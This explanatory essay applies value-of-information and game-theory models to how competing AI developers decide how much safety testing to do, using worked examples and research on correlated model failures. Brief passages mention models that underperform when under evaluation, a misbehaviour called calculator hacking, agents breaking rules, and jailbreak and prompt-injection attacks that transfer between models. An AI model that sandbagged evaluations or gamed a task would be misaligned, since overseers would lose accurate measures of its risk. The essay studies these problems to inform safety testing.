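# How competing AI developers decide how much to learn about shared risks

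## What a developer can learn by testing, and what the knowledge is worth

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff check whether the model will behave dangerously, for example by helping someone make a weapon or break into computers, or by misleading users. The industry calls these checks evaluations. They take skilled people and a lot of computing power, so a company runs fewer than it would like and has to choose among them. The choice depends partly on other companies, because developers build their models by similar methods and a fault in one firm's model may well turn up in another's. A test of one firm's model can therefore provide evidence about another's. Economists study this kind of problem under the heading of information acquisition. They ask how much effort someone should put into learning a fact before acting on it, when others could learn the same fact and act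 on it too.

Suppose a developer's evaluators have one month left before a release, which is enough time for only one of two projects. They can look for a failure that rivals' models may share, such as a way of rewording dangerous requests that gets them past the safety training, or they can test whether the developer's own model does the work that customers will pay for. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reported in July that the pace of development and soaring compute costs were putting pressure on the people who evaluate frontier models, just as those models were becoming harder to measure.

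If a developer spends a month studying the shared failure, a rival may learn the same things and publish them for free, whereas no rival will supply what the developer would learn from a month spent testing its own product's quality. The developer may still have reason to study the shared failure, because its rivals could also decide to leave that work to others, and an overlooked failure may harm the firm far more than a mediocre product would.

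### Two meanings of "shared"

People call a risk shared when a common cause may produce the same failure in several models, or when one firm's failure would harm every firm.

Developers can share the consequences of a failure without sharing its cause. If one developer misconfigures its servers and an AI agent escapes onto the internet, the government may halt releases across the whole industry, though no other firm made that mistake. A shared cause can also have separate consequences for each firm. Five firms' hiring assistants may all mark down the same applicants because their models learned from much the same text, but each firm answers only to its own customers.

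If a common cause makes two models tend to fail together, a finding about one is evidence about the other. A common consequence affects how much of the harm a firm takes into account, because a firm that weighs only its own losses will ignore what its failure does to everyone else. It gives the firm no reason to feel reassured by a rival's clean test, even if a disaster would hurt all firms equally.

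*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies the consequences of a shared risk. It models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence with some risk of doom, and finds a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching it has negative expected value. This result does not require the firms' AI models to have the same flaw.

The cause side is the one that matters for learning, and Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give it a number. They start from the observation that most leading language systems now derive from a small set of foundation models, so that nearly all of them may inherit the same faults. Write λ for the prior risk, the probability before any test that a model is unsafe, and ρ for the risk correlation, which runs from 0 (the two models' safety is independent) to 1 (they are safe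 or unsafe together). The probability that both models are unsafe is then

λ² + ρλ(1 − λ).

With a prior risk of 0.4 for each model, the correlation changes the picture a good deal:

| Risk correlation ρ | Both models unsafe | Own model unsafe, if the rival's is unsafe | Own model unsafe, if the rival's is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

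A developer learns nothing from its rival's fate in the top row and everything in the bottom row. The figures assume that the developer knows the truth about the rival's model. A rival's test result is weaker evidence, because tests miss some problems.

### One developer, one test

It helps to take rivals away for a moment. Choi and colleagues begin with a monopolist, whose problem is simple enough to work by hand. A safe model earns a profit of 1. An unsafe one costs the firm L, its liability, which is the part of the harm that the firm itself bears. If the firm releases without testing, it expects

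(1 − λ) − λL.

With a prior risk λ of 0.4 and a liability L of 2, the expected payoff from releasing is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Holding back earns nothing, so the firm holds back. The expected payoff from releasing is zero when λ equals 1/(1 + L), here one third, so the firm releases only if λ is below that threshold.

Now offer the firm a test with a detection rate β of 0.75, meaning that it finds three in four of the failures that are there. In this model the test never raises a false alarm, so a finding is conclusive. A null result, where the test finds nothing, is only encouraging. Picture 1,000 models like this one. Of these, 600 are safe and all 600 pass. Of the 400 unsafe ones, the test exposes 300 and misses 100. So 700 models pass, and 100 of those are unsafe. After a null result the risk is

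λ(1 − β) / (1 − βλ) = 0.1/0.7 = 1/7.

One seventh is well below one third, and the firm releases.

Before running the test, the firm has a 0.6 chance of releasing a safe model, a 0.1 chance of releasing an unsafe one, and a 0.3 chance of catching the problem and earning nothing. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Without the test it would have held the model back and earned zero, so the test is worth 0.4. The test costs 0.2, so the firm buys it and is 0.2 better off on average.

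Choi and colleagues give the informational value of testing as λβL, the liability that the firm expects to save, which is 0.6 in this example. That figure correctly measures the gain from releasing after a test compared with releasing without one. But the firm would not have released without a test, so its gain over what it would actually have done is 0.4.

Economists and statisticians call this comparison with the next-best decision the value of information. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, written for health modelling, distinguishes the value of learning everything from the value of collecting one particular dataset. A perfect test would be worth 0.6 to the developer, because it could then release every safe model and no unsafe ones, while the available test is worth 0.4. The guide also includes a measure of the most that research on one unknown could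 be worth if the others stayed unresolved. The developer with a month to spend would want a figure like this for each of its two projects.

### When a test is worth nothing

A test has value only if some result would change what the firm does. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a version of this for a firm that monitors an AI agent already in use. If the firm can't repair anything, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, evaluation has no gross value no matter how much the firm does, and the firm takes a net loss equal to the cost of the evaluation.

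The same holds for release. If the prior risk is 0.4, a test that catches a quarter of all failures would lower the risk after a null result to exactly one third. The firm would then be indifferent between releasing and holding back, so the test would be worth nothing. A test that costs 0.2 would have to catch at least half of all failures to break even.

The starting belief matters just as much. Keep the detection rate at 0.75 and the liability at 2, and vary the prior risk:

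| Prior risk λ | Best payoff without the test | Payoff with the test, before its cost | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.70 (release) | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.33 | 0 (indifferent) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 (hold back) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0 (hold back) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0 (hold back) | 0 | 0 |

A test is worth most to a developer that is close to indifferent between releasing and holding back. A developer confident that its system is safe would release without the test, so it benefits only in the occasional case where the test stops a harmful release. At a prior risk of 0.7, even a null result leaves the risk at about 0.37, still above the threshold for release, so the developer holds back whatever the result. If the test costs 0.2, the developer buys it only when the prior risk is between about 0.13 and 0.53. Anything that changes its beliefs about the risk, including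 news of a rival's result, can therefore change whether testing is worthwhile.

Being able to repair a failure widens that range. Suppose the developer can fully fix a failure for 0.5, but only after a test has located it. The test locates a failure 30% of the time, and each time the developer nets 0.5 instead of nothing, which raises the value of the test from 0.4 to 0.55. Zhang and Esposito add that when a developer has two candidate faults and can afford to repair only one, the finding is worth the difference in value between the two repairs, so the value of testing has no simple relationship to the capacity to repair.

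Test results also go out of date. Zhang and Esposito studied 2,611 scored recordings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. They estimated that after about five weeks, unexplained drift in the agent's reliability made a forecast uncertain by as much as the largest change they had seen from a software update. They call this estimate imprecise, and it comes from one product at one firm.

### How much real tests catch

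No developer knows its detection rate precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a gap between how models perform in evaluations before release and how they behave in the world. Testing can't anticipate every way a model might fail, and in experiments some models have underperformed when under evaluation. Each of these problems lowers β by an amount that is hard to estimate from the test itself.

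OpenAI has published unusually direct evidence that testing can predict how a model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After release, they compared these forecasts with the misbehaviour users encountered. Among misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts on the same categories and 50% for random guessing.

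The largest error was for a type of misbehaviour the researchers call calculator hacking. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They trace most of the error to differences between the simulated and the real environment, which better engineering may reduce. These forecasts estimate how often a behaviour occurs, but the formal model uses a single β for an AI model that is either safe or unsafe, so it can't represent a developer that detects a failure and still badly misjudges its frequency.

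The simulation was also compared with a forecast that takes much less work, which assumes that each misbehaviour will stay as common as it was in the previous model. The simulation did better in only 11 of 20 categories, and no better on average. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it did better in 8. This is roughly what the value of information implies, because a test adds little when the developer's existing guess is close.

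### Who bears the harm

So far, the liability of 2 has stood for everything an unsafe release costs the firm. Suppose instead that 2 is the total harm and the firm bears only a quarter of it, so L is 0.5. Releasing without testing is then worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 to the firm. The test would catch a failure 30% of the time and save the firm 0.5 each time, an expected saving of 0.15. The test costs 0.2, so the firm releases without testing, even though the test would have prevented an expected harm of 0.6, of which 0.45 falls on other people. In this example, any firm that bears less than a third of the harm makes the same choice.

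More liability does not always lead to more testing, because a firm that would otherwise hold back can value a test more when it bears somewhat less of the harm. As liability L rises from zero, the private value of the test climbs to 0.45 at L = 1.5, then falls to 0.4 at L = 2 and 0.2 at L = 4. Past the peak, the firm would hold back without the test, so the test is useful only because it might let the firm release with some risk remaining. That chance is worth less as the firm becomes liable for more of the harm.

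The firm also leaves benefits to consumers out of its calculation. If a safe model earns the firm a profit of 1 and gives consumers a further benefit C, and an unsafe one does total harm D, Choi and colleagues find that the monopolist's release decisions match what is best for society when its liability L is D/(1 + C). With C at 1 and D at 4, the right liability is 2. A firm liable for the whole harm would be too cautious, because it would bear all of the damage but receive only half of the benefit.

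That rule settles when to release, but not quite how much to test. In Choi and colleagues' model, testing takes time but no money. If the test also cost money, even a firm with the right liability would value it at 0.4 while society values it at 0.8, so the firm would not buy a test costing 0.5 even though society would benefit. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a related gap in a supply chain, where the firm that provides the underlying language model may invest too little in safety because the businesses that build on the model do not fully compensate the firm for the gains.

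Optimism about risk can lead a developer to skip a worthwhile test, just as low liability can. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that developers are more optimistic about harm than the rest of society. In the running example, a developer that puts the risk at 0.1 when it is actually 0.4 values the test at 0.15 and skips it. Liability of 2 doesn't help, because the developer doesn't expect to pay.

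### Learning by releasing

A developer can also find out whether a model is safe by releasing it. Choi and colleagues give their monopolist two periods. It can release the model in the first and withdraw it if it proves unsafe, or test in the first and release in the second after a null result.

In the running example, immediate release and testing first are equally good if the two periods count equally. Immediate release loses 0.2 in the first period and gains 0.6 in the second, when the firm keeps the model only if it is known to be safe. Testing first earns nothing in the first period and 0.4 in the second. If the second period counts for half as much as the first, testing is worth 0.2 and immediate release 0.1. If the second period counts for more than the first, immediate release is better, because certainty about safety is then worth more. If the firm can't withdraw the model, immediate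 release loses 0.2 in both periods, and testing is much better.

When the periods are equal, the monopolist never uses a test with a detection rate below one half. If the risk is below one half, it releases the model immediately, and the model is tested through public use. Otherwise, it abandons the model.

Real releases often fall between laboratory testing and testing on the public. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a way to learn about risks from a limited group before a wider release. In their model, a single developer tests on more users than a social planner would, because the test itself exposes people to harm and the developer counts only the part of that harm it bears itself. A developer will therefore tend to do too little laboratory testing, which costs it money, but may do too much testing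 on the public, which exposes other people to harm.

### When the other firms choose too

When a developer has rivals, the value of a test depends on what they do, which in turn depends on what they expect the developer to do. The usual tool for such problems is the Nash equilibrium. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* defines it informally as a situation in which each player's action is the best one given its beliefs about the others' choices, and those beliefs are correct. In equilibrium, no firm can do better by changing only its own testing. The outcome may still be a poor one, because two firms may each skip a test that each would like the other to run.

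Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer's *Multimarket Oligopoly* introduced two terms for how competitors' choices affect each other. Testing decisions are what they call strategic substitutes when more testing by a rival lowers a developer's gain from its own. For example, if two developers' models are likely to have the same flaw and one developer publishes its test results, the other has less to learn by searching for that flaw.

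Testing efforts are strategic complements when more testing by a rival raises the gain from one's own. This can happen when well-informed rivals hold back if they find a flaw. A developer that releases without testing is then most likely to have the market to itself when its product is bad, and better testing by its rivals makes its ignorance more dangerous. Both effects require the models to fail together to some degree. If the risk correlation is zero, a rival's tests give a developer no information about its own model.

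## How far failures are shared between developers' models

How much a developer can learn from a rival's tests depends on the size of the risk correlation, ρ. In the model of Choi and colleagues, when a rival's model proves unsafe, a developer's estimate of its own risk rises from λ to

λ + ρ(1 − λ),

which is a fraction ρ of the way from the prior to certainty.

λ and ρ also give the chance that exactly one model is unsafe, 2λ(1 − λ)(1 − ρ), and the chance that both are safe, (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ). The table below adds these to the earlier figures for a prior risk of 0.4. The last column is for the case where the developer also tests its own model, with a detection rate of 0.75, and finds nothing.

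| Risk correlation ρ | Both unsafe | Exactly one unsafe | Both safe | Own risk after rival's failure | Own risk after rival's failure and own null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Choi and colleagues show that a null result outweighs the rival's failure, leaving the risk below the prior, if the detection rate β is greater than ρ/(λ + ρ(1 − λ)). When the correlation ρ is 0.5, β must be above 0.71, and the detection rate of the test in the example is only just above that.

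Even when the developer's own clean test outweighs the bad news from a rival, the remaining risk of 0.37 is still above its release threshold of one third. In this example, if the correlation is above about 0.44, the developer won't release its model after a rival's failure, even if its own test is clean. It would be useful to know whether the correlation between real models is above or below that level.

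### Why models might fail together

The observation behind ρ, that many systems now derive from a few foundation models, comes from Rishi Bommasani and his co-authors, who called it homogenization. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani (2022) hypothesized that decision-makers who share components, such as training data or a model, produce more similar outcomes. On benchmarks of algorithmic fairness, sharing training data reliably had this effect, so the same people tended to lose out everywhere. The results for systems built on one foundation model were mixed, because they depended heavily on how each builder had adapted the model.

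The largest developers train their own foundation models, so their systems have less in common than those of two start-ups that adapt the same model. But they still train on much of the same public text and use similar architectures and training methods.

Some developers also train on text that other models wrote, which may pass on faults. In experiments on "subliminal learning", a "teacher" model with some trait, such as an obsession with cats, writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes picks up the trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student can acquire a related trait more strongly than the original one, so a check for the original alone could miss the change. Researchers dispute how general the effect is, as the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) shows (LoRA is a fine-tuning method that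 takes relatively little compute). Most rivals' models are also much less closely linked than a teacher and its student.

Shared suppliers are another possible cause. If two developers buy test environments from the same firm, both may overlook whatever that firm left out. Nobody seems to have measured this, but something similar has happened with public benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mistakes in the answers to older benchmarks that had been copied unchanged into later ones.

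Each developer chooses its own safety training, instructions and tools, and these can change when a model fails. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared two small models acting as agents. Llama 3.1 often broke the rules even in the simplest scenarios, while Mistral 7B followed them in those scenarios but did much worse when the task was ambiguous or complicated. The developer of either model would have learned little from the other's failures about where to look for its own.

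### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong, using data from two public leaderboards. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on the other, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

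Company names were an unreliable guide to which models shared errors. A Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

These figures describe only cases where two models have both failed. They are not estimates of ρ, which also depends on how often the models fail on the same questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, but at least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions.

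Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, come closer. They asked models to judge which of two responses was better, marked each judgement right or wrong against a reference label, and calculated the correlation between models' errors. Choi and colleagues' ρ is the same statistic, an ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, but it describes whole models rather than individual questions.

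The average correlation among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was 0.56 on 400 general pairs and 0.60 on 300 pairs from a safety dataset. Taken at face value, a correlation of 0.56, which is above the line at 0.44, would raise a developer's estimate of its own risk from 0.4 to 0.74 after a rival's failure. On the general pairs, leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, which would raise the estimate from 0.4 to 0.44. On these figures, a leading developer would learn far more from the failures of its closest competitors than from those of small open models, which are much easier for outsiders to study.

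The correlation also varies with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions and found that the errors of Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74, whereas those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which scored how far models' answers deviated on 62 tasks, found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini and an average of 0.90 among a group of weaker models. A developer therefore can't use one value of ρ for a given rival for every kind of failure.

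Part of the correlation comes from the questions, since many models tend to give the same wrong answer to some of them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to remove this part. They ran 38 models five times each on ten benchmarks, and for each pair they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question leads models to the same wrong answer. The remaining agreement was small but positive. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, it averaged 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.09 for those with the least similar.

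Which figure a developer should use depends on what it already knows. If its staff know that nearly every model fails a question, they learn nothing from a rival's failure on it, so only the agreement that remains after correcting for difficulty counts. When nobody has thought to look for a failure, developers also learn from the first rival's failure that the problem is hard, so the uncorrected figure is the better guide.

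### Whether better models fail more alike

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Accurate models often agree because they are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show. The remaining agreement rose with capability. Harder questions accounted for little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

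Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, though the size of the effect differed between their two leaderboards. On the smaller one, agreement on wrong answers was about 13 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2 points higher when they came from the same company. On the larger one, the increases were 5 points for accuracy, 7 for a shared company and 8 for a shared architecture.

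The cause is unclear. Hossain and colleagues tested whether preference training was responsible by applying a common form of it to three small open models. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

Some of these shared mistakes may also have a less worrying explanation. If a benchmark's answer is wrong, every good model will disagree with it in the same way. Kim and colleagues' leaderboards use questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched 5,984 of these questions to a re-annotation that flags 6.25% of them as errors.

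A small error rate like this matters more as models improve. If the answer key to a test with two options per question is wrong 5% of the time, two models that actually err on 3% of questions, independently of each other, would each score about 92%, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.59. The three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study averaged 92% on the general pairs, with a correlation of 0.56.

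That doesn't prove that faulty labels produced their result. On the safety pairs, where the same models scored only 71%, the labels would have to be wrong about a quarter of the time to produce a correlation of 0.60. And *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, found strongly correlated errors, and removing suspect answers barely changed the correlation. But small models make plenty of real mistakes, so a few bad labels hardly affect the correlation between their errors. For the best models, the high correlations on ordinary benchmarks are weaker evidence of shared failures than they look.

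The format of a test can also mislead. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models. Ali traced the largest pattern, after overall skill, to a preference for certain answer letters. The pattern depended on a single small model.

### Weaknesses that carry over

Some researchers look directly for weaknesses that models share. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) charted the failures of three Anthropic models, one from Meta and one from Mistral on a grid of behaviours. For each pair of models, it divided the number of weak spots they shared by the number found in at least one of them. The results ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. If both models in a pair have the same number of weak spots, this means that 65% to 82% of each model's weak spots also appear in the other.

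Models from the same developer didn't overlap more than models from different developers. The three Anthropic models scored between 0.48 and 0.55 with one another, and the highest overlap was between Meta's model and Mistral's. However, two models that were weak almost everywhere would overlap heavily by chance, so a high overlap doesn't necessarily mean that their weaknesses are correlated.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) tested attacks designed for one model on others. Many still worked, and the paper interprets this as a sign of shared vulnerabilities and a risk of correlated failures. Attacks found on some models, including OpenAI's o3, transferred better than most, and some models were more vulnerable to attacks found on others. A single ρ for each pair of models can't represent this asymmetry, because it implies that two equally risky models are equally informative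 about each other.

Public competitions may also exaggerate how much attacks transfer between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) notes that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. Two models may then appear to share a weakness partly because the same people looked for it in both.

### Rare and severe failures

A developer deciding whether to release a model worries most about rare, serious failures, and ordinary benchmarks contain few of these. Wrong exam answers usually reflect missing knowledge or poor reasoning, while helping someone with a weapon is a failure of safety training. Each company does safety training in its own way, so the correlation between developers' models could be quite different for these failures than for exam errors. *Chain of Risk* (2026) tested the safety of 15 models and found that most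 prompts led to little harm and serious failures were sparse, so an average over all the prompts would mostly reflect the harmless cases.

Correlation is also hard to estimate when failures are rare. Suppose two models each fail on one prompt in 1,000, with a correlation of 0.5. In 10,000 prompts, each would fail about ten times, and about five of those failures would be on the same prompts. Independent models would almost never fail on the same prompt, so researchers could quickly tell that the failures are related. But five shared failures out of ten are compatible with a correlation from about 0.2 to 0.8, so researchers couldn't tell whether it is above or below the line at 0.44.

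The closest thing to a large experiment on rare failures comes from software. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write versions of a missile-interception program from the same specification. They kept the 48 versions that passed 200 test cases and ran each on a million more. A version failed on only 387 inputs on average, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found the same kind of clustering in 1986 with 27 human programmers, which suggests that a shared task can be enough to produce shared failures.

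Diversity still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues combined versions in threes and used each trio's majority answer, the average number of failures fell to 131, and about two thirds of the trios never failed.

Counting the tests that two models both fail may understate how much the models have in common. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. They read the faulty code and found that programs failing different tests often had the same underlying fault. If a developer only re-runs the test that a rival's model failed, its own model could pass and still have the flaw.

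With more than two developers, correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. For example, three models might each fail half the time, with no correlation between any two. If their failures are fully independent, all three fail together one time in eight. But if the third fails exactly when the first two both fail or both succeed, every pair is still uncorrelated, and all three fail together one time in four.

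Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found such a gap in practice. All 67 models in the sample, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while the correlations between pairs of models implied a rate of about 2.3%. With only 17 shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Still, a firm or regulator that relied on pairwise figures could badly underestimate the chance of a failure across the whole industry.

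Better estimates would require running the same tests for severe failures on several developers' models and comparing the results prompt by prompt. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes, as future work, a benchmark that would do part of this by testing whether failures found in one open model predict failures in models such as Claude and Gemini. OpenAI's method of replaying the openings of real conversations could supply more natural prompts if several developers were willing to use the same ones. The tests would have to cover early versions as well as released ones, because a developer may fix a shared flaw before release, and tests of the released model would then miss it. Developers would also need to publish the tests their models passed, because failures alone don't show how often one model responds safely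 to a prompt that another fails on.

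## When a rival's testing replaces one's own, and when it makes it more valuable

A developer that can read a rival's test results has less to learn from its own tests, so it may run fewer of them. In the simplest case, two firms sell in separate markets, so neither loses when the other does well. Their models are either both safe or both unsafe (a risk correlation of 1), and each firm publishes its test results. The prior risk that the models are unsafe is 0.4. A safe release earns 1 and an unsafe one loses 2. A test costs 0.2 and catches 75% of failures.

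A single test by either firm is worth 0.4 to each firm. If a second test's errors are independent of the first's, it catches three quarters of the failures the first missed, so the two together miss one failure in sixteen. Each firm can then expect 0.6 − 2 × 0.4/16 = 0.55.

| Published tests | Payoff of each firm, before costs | Added by the last test, for each firm | Added by the last test, for the pair |
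|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

A firm would gain 0.15 from running the second test, less than the test's cost of 0.2, so it does not run it, even though the two firms together would gain 0.30. The joint payoff is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 with one test and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7 with two, so free riding lowers their joint payoff by 0.1. If a test cost less than 0.15, both firms would test. If it cost between 0.4 and 0.8, neither would run even the first test, although the pair would gain from it.

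The loss from free riding depends on the two firms' tests having independent errors. If both tests miss the same failures, the second adds nothing, and the firms lose nothing when only one of them tests. Free riding does the most damage when the second firm's evaluators would have looked for different failures.

It also matters that both firms decide before either has a result. If a firm could wait for the first result, it would run a second test only after a null result, which happens 70% of the time. The second test would then be worth 0.15/0.7, or about 0.21, which is just above its cost.

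In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) studied firms in this position, which learn over time from their own trials and each other's. They found that firms free ride, as expected, but also that a firm may experiment more today because its results will lead others to experiment sooner. In the example, a firm that tests first nets 0.2 if the rival then does nothing, and 0.35 if the rival follows a null result with its own test.

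### Which firm runs the test

When the firms decide at the same time, there are two equilibria in which exactly one of them tests. The firm that tests nets 0.2 and the other gets 0.4, so each would rather rely on its rival. The model doesn't determine which firm will test.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each firm tests with some probability p that leaves the other indifferent. A firm's test is worth 0.4 if the rival doesn't test and 0.15 if it does, so

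0.4(1 − p) + 0.15p = 0.2,

which gives p = 0.8. Both firms test 64% of the time, and nobody tests 4% of the time. Each firm expects 0.32, for a joint payoff of 0.64. This is better than having one certain tester, because the second test that the pair needs often takes place. Real firms don't toss coins over their evaluations, but they may be unsure about each other's budgets and priorities, and p can stand for that uncertainty.

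At a prior risk of 0.4, both firms hold back if nobody tests, which keeps safe models off the market. At a prior risk of 0.3, each firm tests with probability 0.74 and would release its model if nobody tested, so about 7% of the time both release untested models.

With n firms that all share the risk and read each other's results, the condition becomes

0.6(1 − 0.75p)ⁿ⁻¹ − 0.2(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.2.

The first term is what one more test saves by catching failures all the other tests missed. The second corrects for the case where no other firm tests, since the firm would then have held back anyway.

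| Number of firms | Chance that each firm tests | Chance that nobody tests | Payoff of each firm | Payoff with the best number of tests and shared costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 0.32 | 0.35 (2 tests) |
| 3 | 46% | 16% | 0.31 | 0.42 (2 tests) |
| 5 | 25% | 24% | 0.31 | 0.47 (2 tests) |
| 10 | 11% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.53 (3 tests) |

As the number of firms grows, the chance that nobody tests approaches 34%. A larger industry has more to gain from each published result, but each firm can expect to gain almost nothing from the extra firms, because every firm relies more on the others to test.

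Firms can settle who tests more easily when their stakes are unequal. If one firm has twice as much at stake as the other, a second test is worth 0.30 to it, which is enough for it to test regardless of what the other firm does. The firm with less at stake then has no reason to test, so the risk still gets only one test when two would be better.

### When failures are only partly shared

So far the two models have been either both safe or both unsafe. When the correlation is lower, the rival is testing a model that may be safe even if the firm's own is unsafe, or the reverse. The table assumes that each firm tests its own model and publishes the result.

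| Risk correlation ρ | Value of the rival's test to a firm that doesn't test | Value of the firm's own test, if the rival also tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Up to a correlation of about 0.26, the rival's test does not reduce the value of the firm's own, because a clean result for the rival's model would lower the firm's estimate of its own risk, but not enough for the firm to release its model. The value of the firm's own test falls below its cost of 0.2 only when the correlation is above 0.81.

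This threshold is higher than the correlations between the errors of leading models from different developers, which were roughly 0.4 to 0.6 on general and safety questions and 0.74 on forecasts, so both firms in the example would test. If a test cost 0.3, however, the threshold would fall to 0.44, and leading developers would have reason to rely on one another. Developers are therefore most likely to free ride when a test is expensive and the failures it looks for come from a common method or common data.

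### Who reads whose results

Some developers share findings privately with partners, and some findings reach only one firm's customers, so not every firm can see every result. Economists represent this pattern of sharing as a network, in which a link between two firms means that each benefits from the other's work.

In *Public goods in networks*, Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) proved that every such network has an equilibrium in which some members contribute and the rest free ride. Many networks have no other kind of equilibrium. They also found that this specialization can benefit the group as a whole if the contributors have links to many others.

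The running example has a simple version of their structure, because a firm tests exactly when none of its neighbours does. Economists call this a best-shot game. According to *Games on Networks* (2013), a set of lecture slides, its equilibria are the patterns of testing in which no two testers are neighbours and every firm that doesn't test has a neighbour that does.

Suppose five firms form a star, in which the central firm exchanges results with each of the other four. In one equilibrium, the central firm tests and the other four rely on it, so the total payoff is 5 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.8. In another, the four outer firms test and the central firm relies on them. The industry then pays for four tests, and the total payoff is 1.4.

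Bramoullé and Kranton point out that adding a link can leave a network worse off because, although the linked firms gain access to more information, they have less incentive to contribute. Suppose two separate stars each have a centre that tests and three outer firms that rely on it, and the total payoff is 2.8. If the two centres start to share results, one of them will stop testing, and the three firms that relied on it will have to test for themselves. Even in the best equilibrium, there are then four tests instead of two, and the total payoff falls to 2.6.

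This result depends on the centre not passing on what it learns. If every firm published everything, each would learn from all the others, and exactly one would test. *Public goods in networks with constraints on sharing* (Gerke, Gutin and colleagues, 2019) lets each member decide which neighbours may benefit from its work, and still finds equilibria in which some members contribute and the rest free ride. *An Equilibrium Model of Experimentation on Networks* (Meyer-ter-Vehn and Board, 2022) finds that members experiment less when they expect to learn from their neighbours later.

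### When one test is not enough

One published test can make another more valuable. At a prior risk of 0.6, a single null result lowers the risk to 0.27, only a little below the release threshold of one third, so one test is worth 0.10. A second null result lowers the risk to under 0.09, so the second test adds 0.225, more than the first.

| Prior risk λ | Value of the first published test | Value added by the second | What firms do if a test costs 0.2 |
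|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.04 | Neither tests |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | One tests |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.23 | Both test or neither does |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | Both test or neither does |
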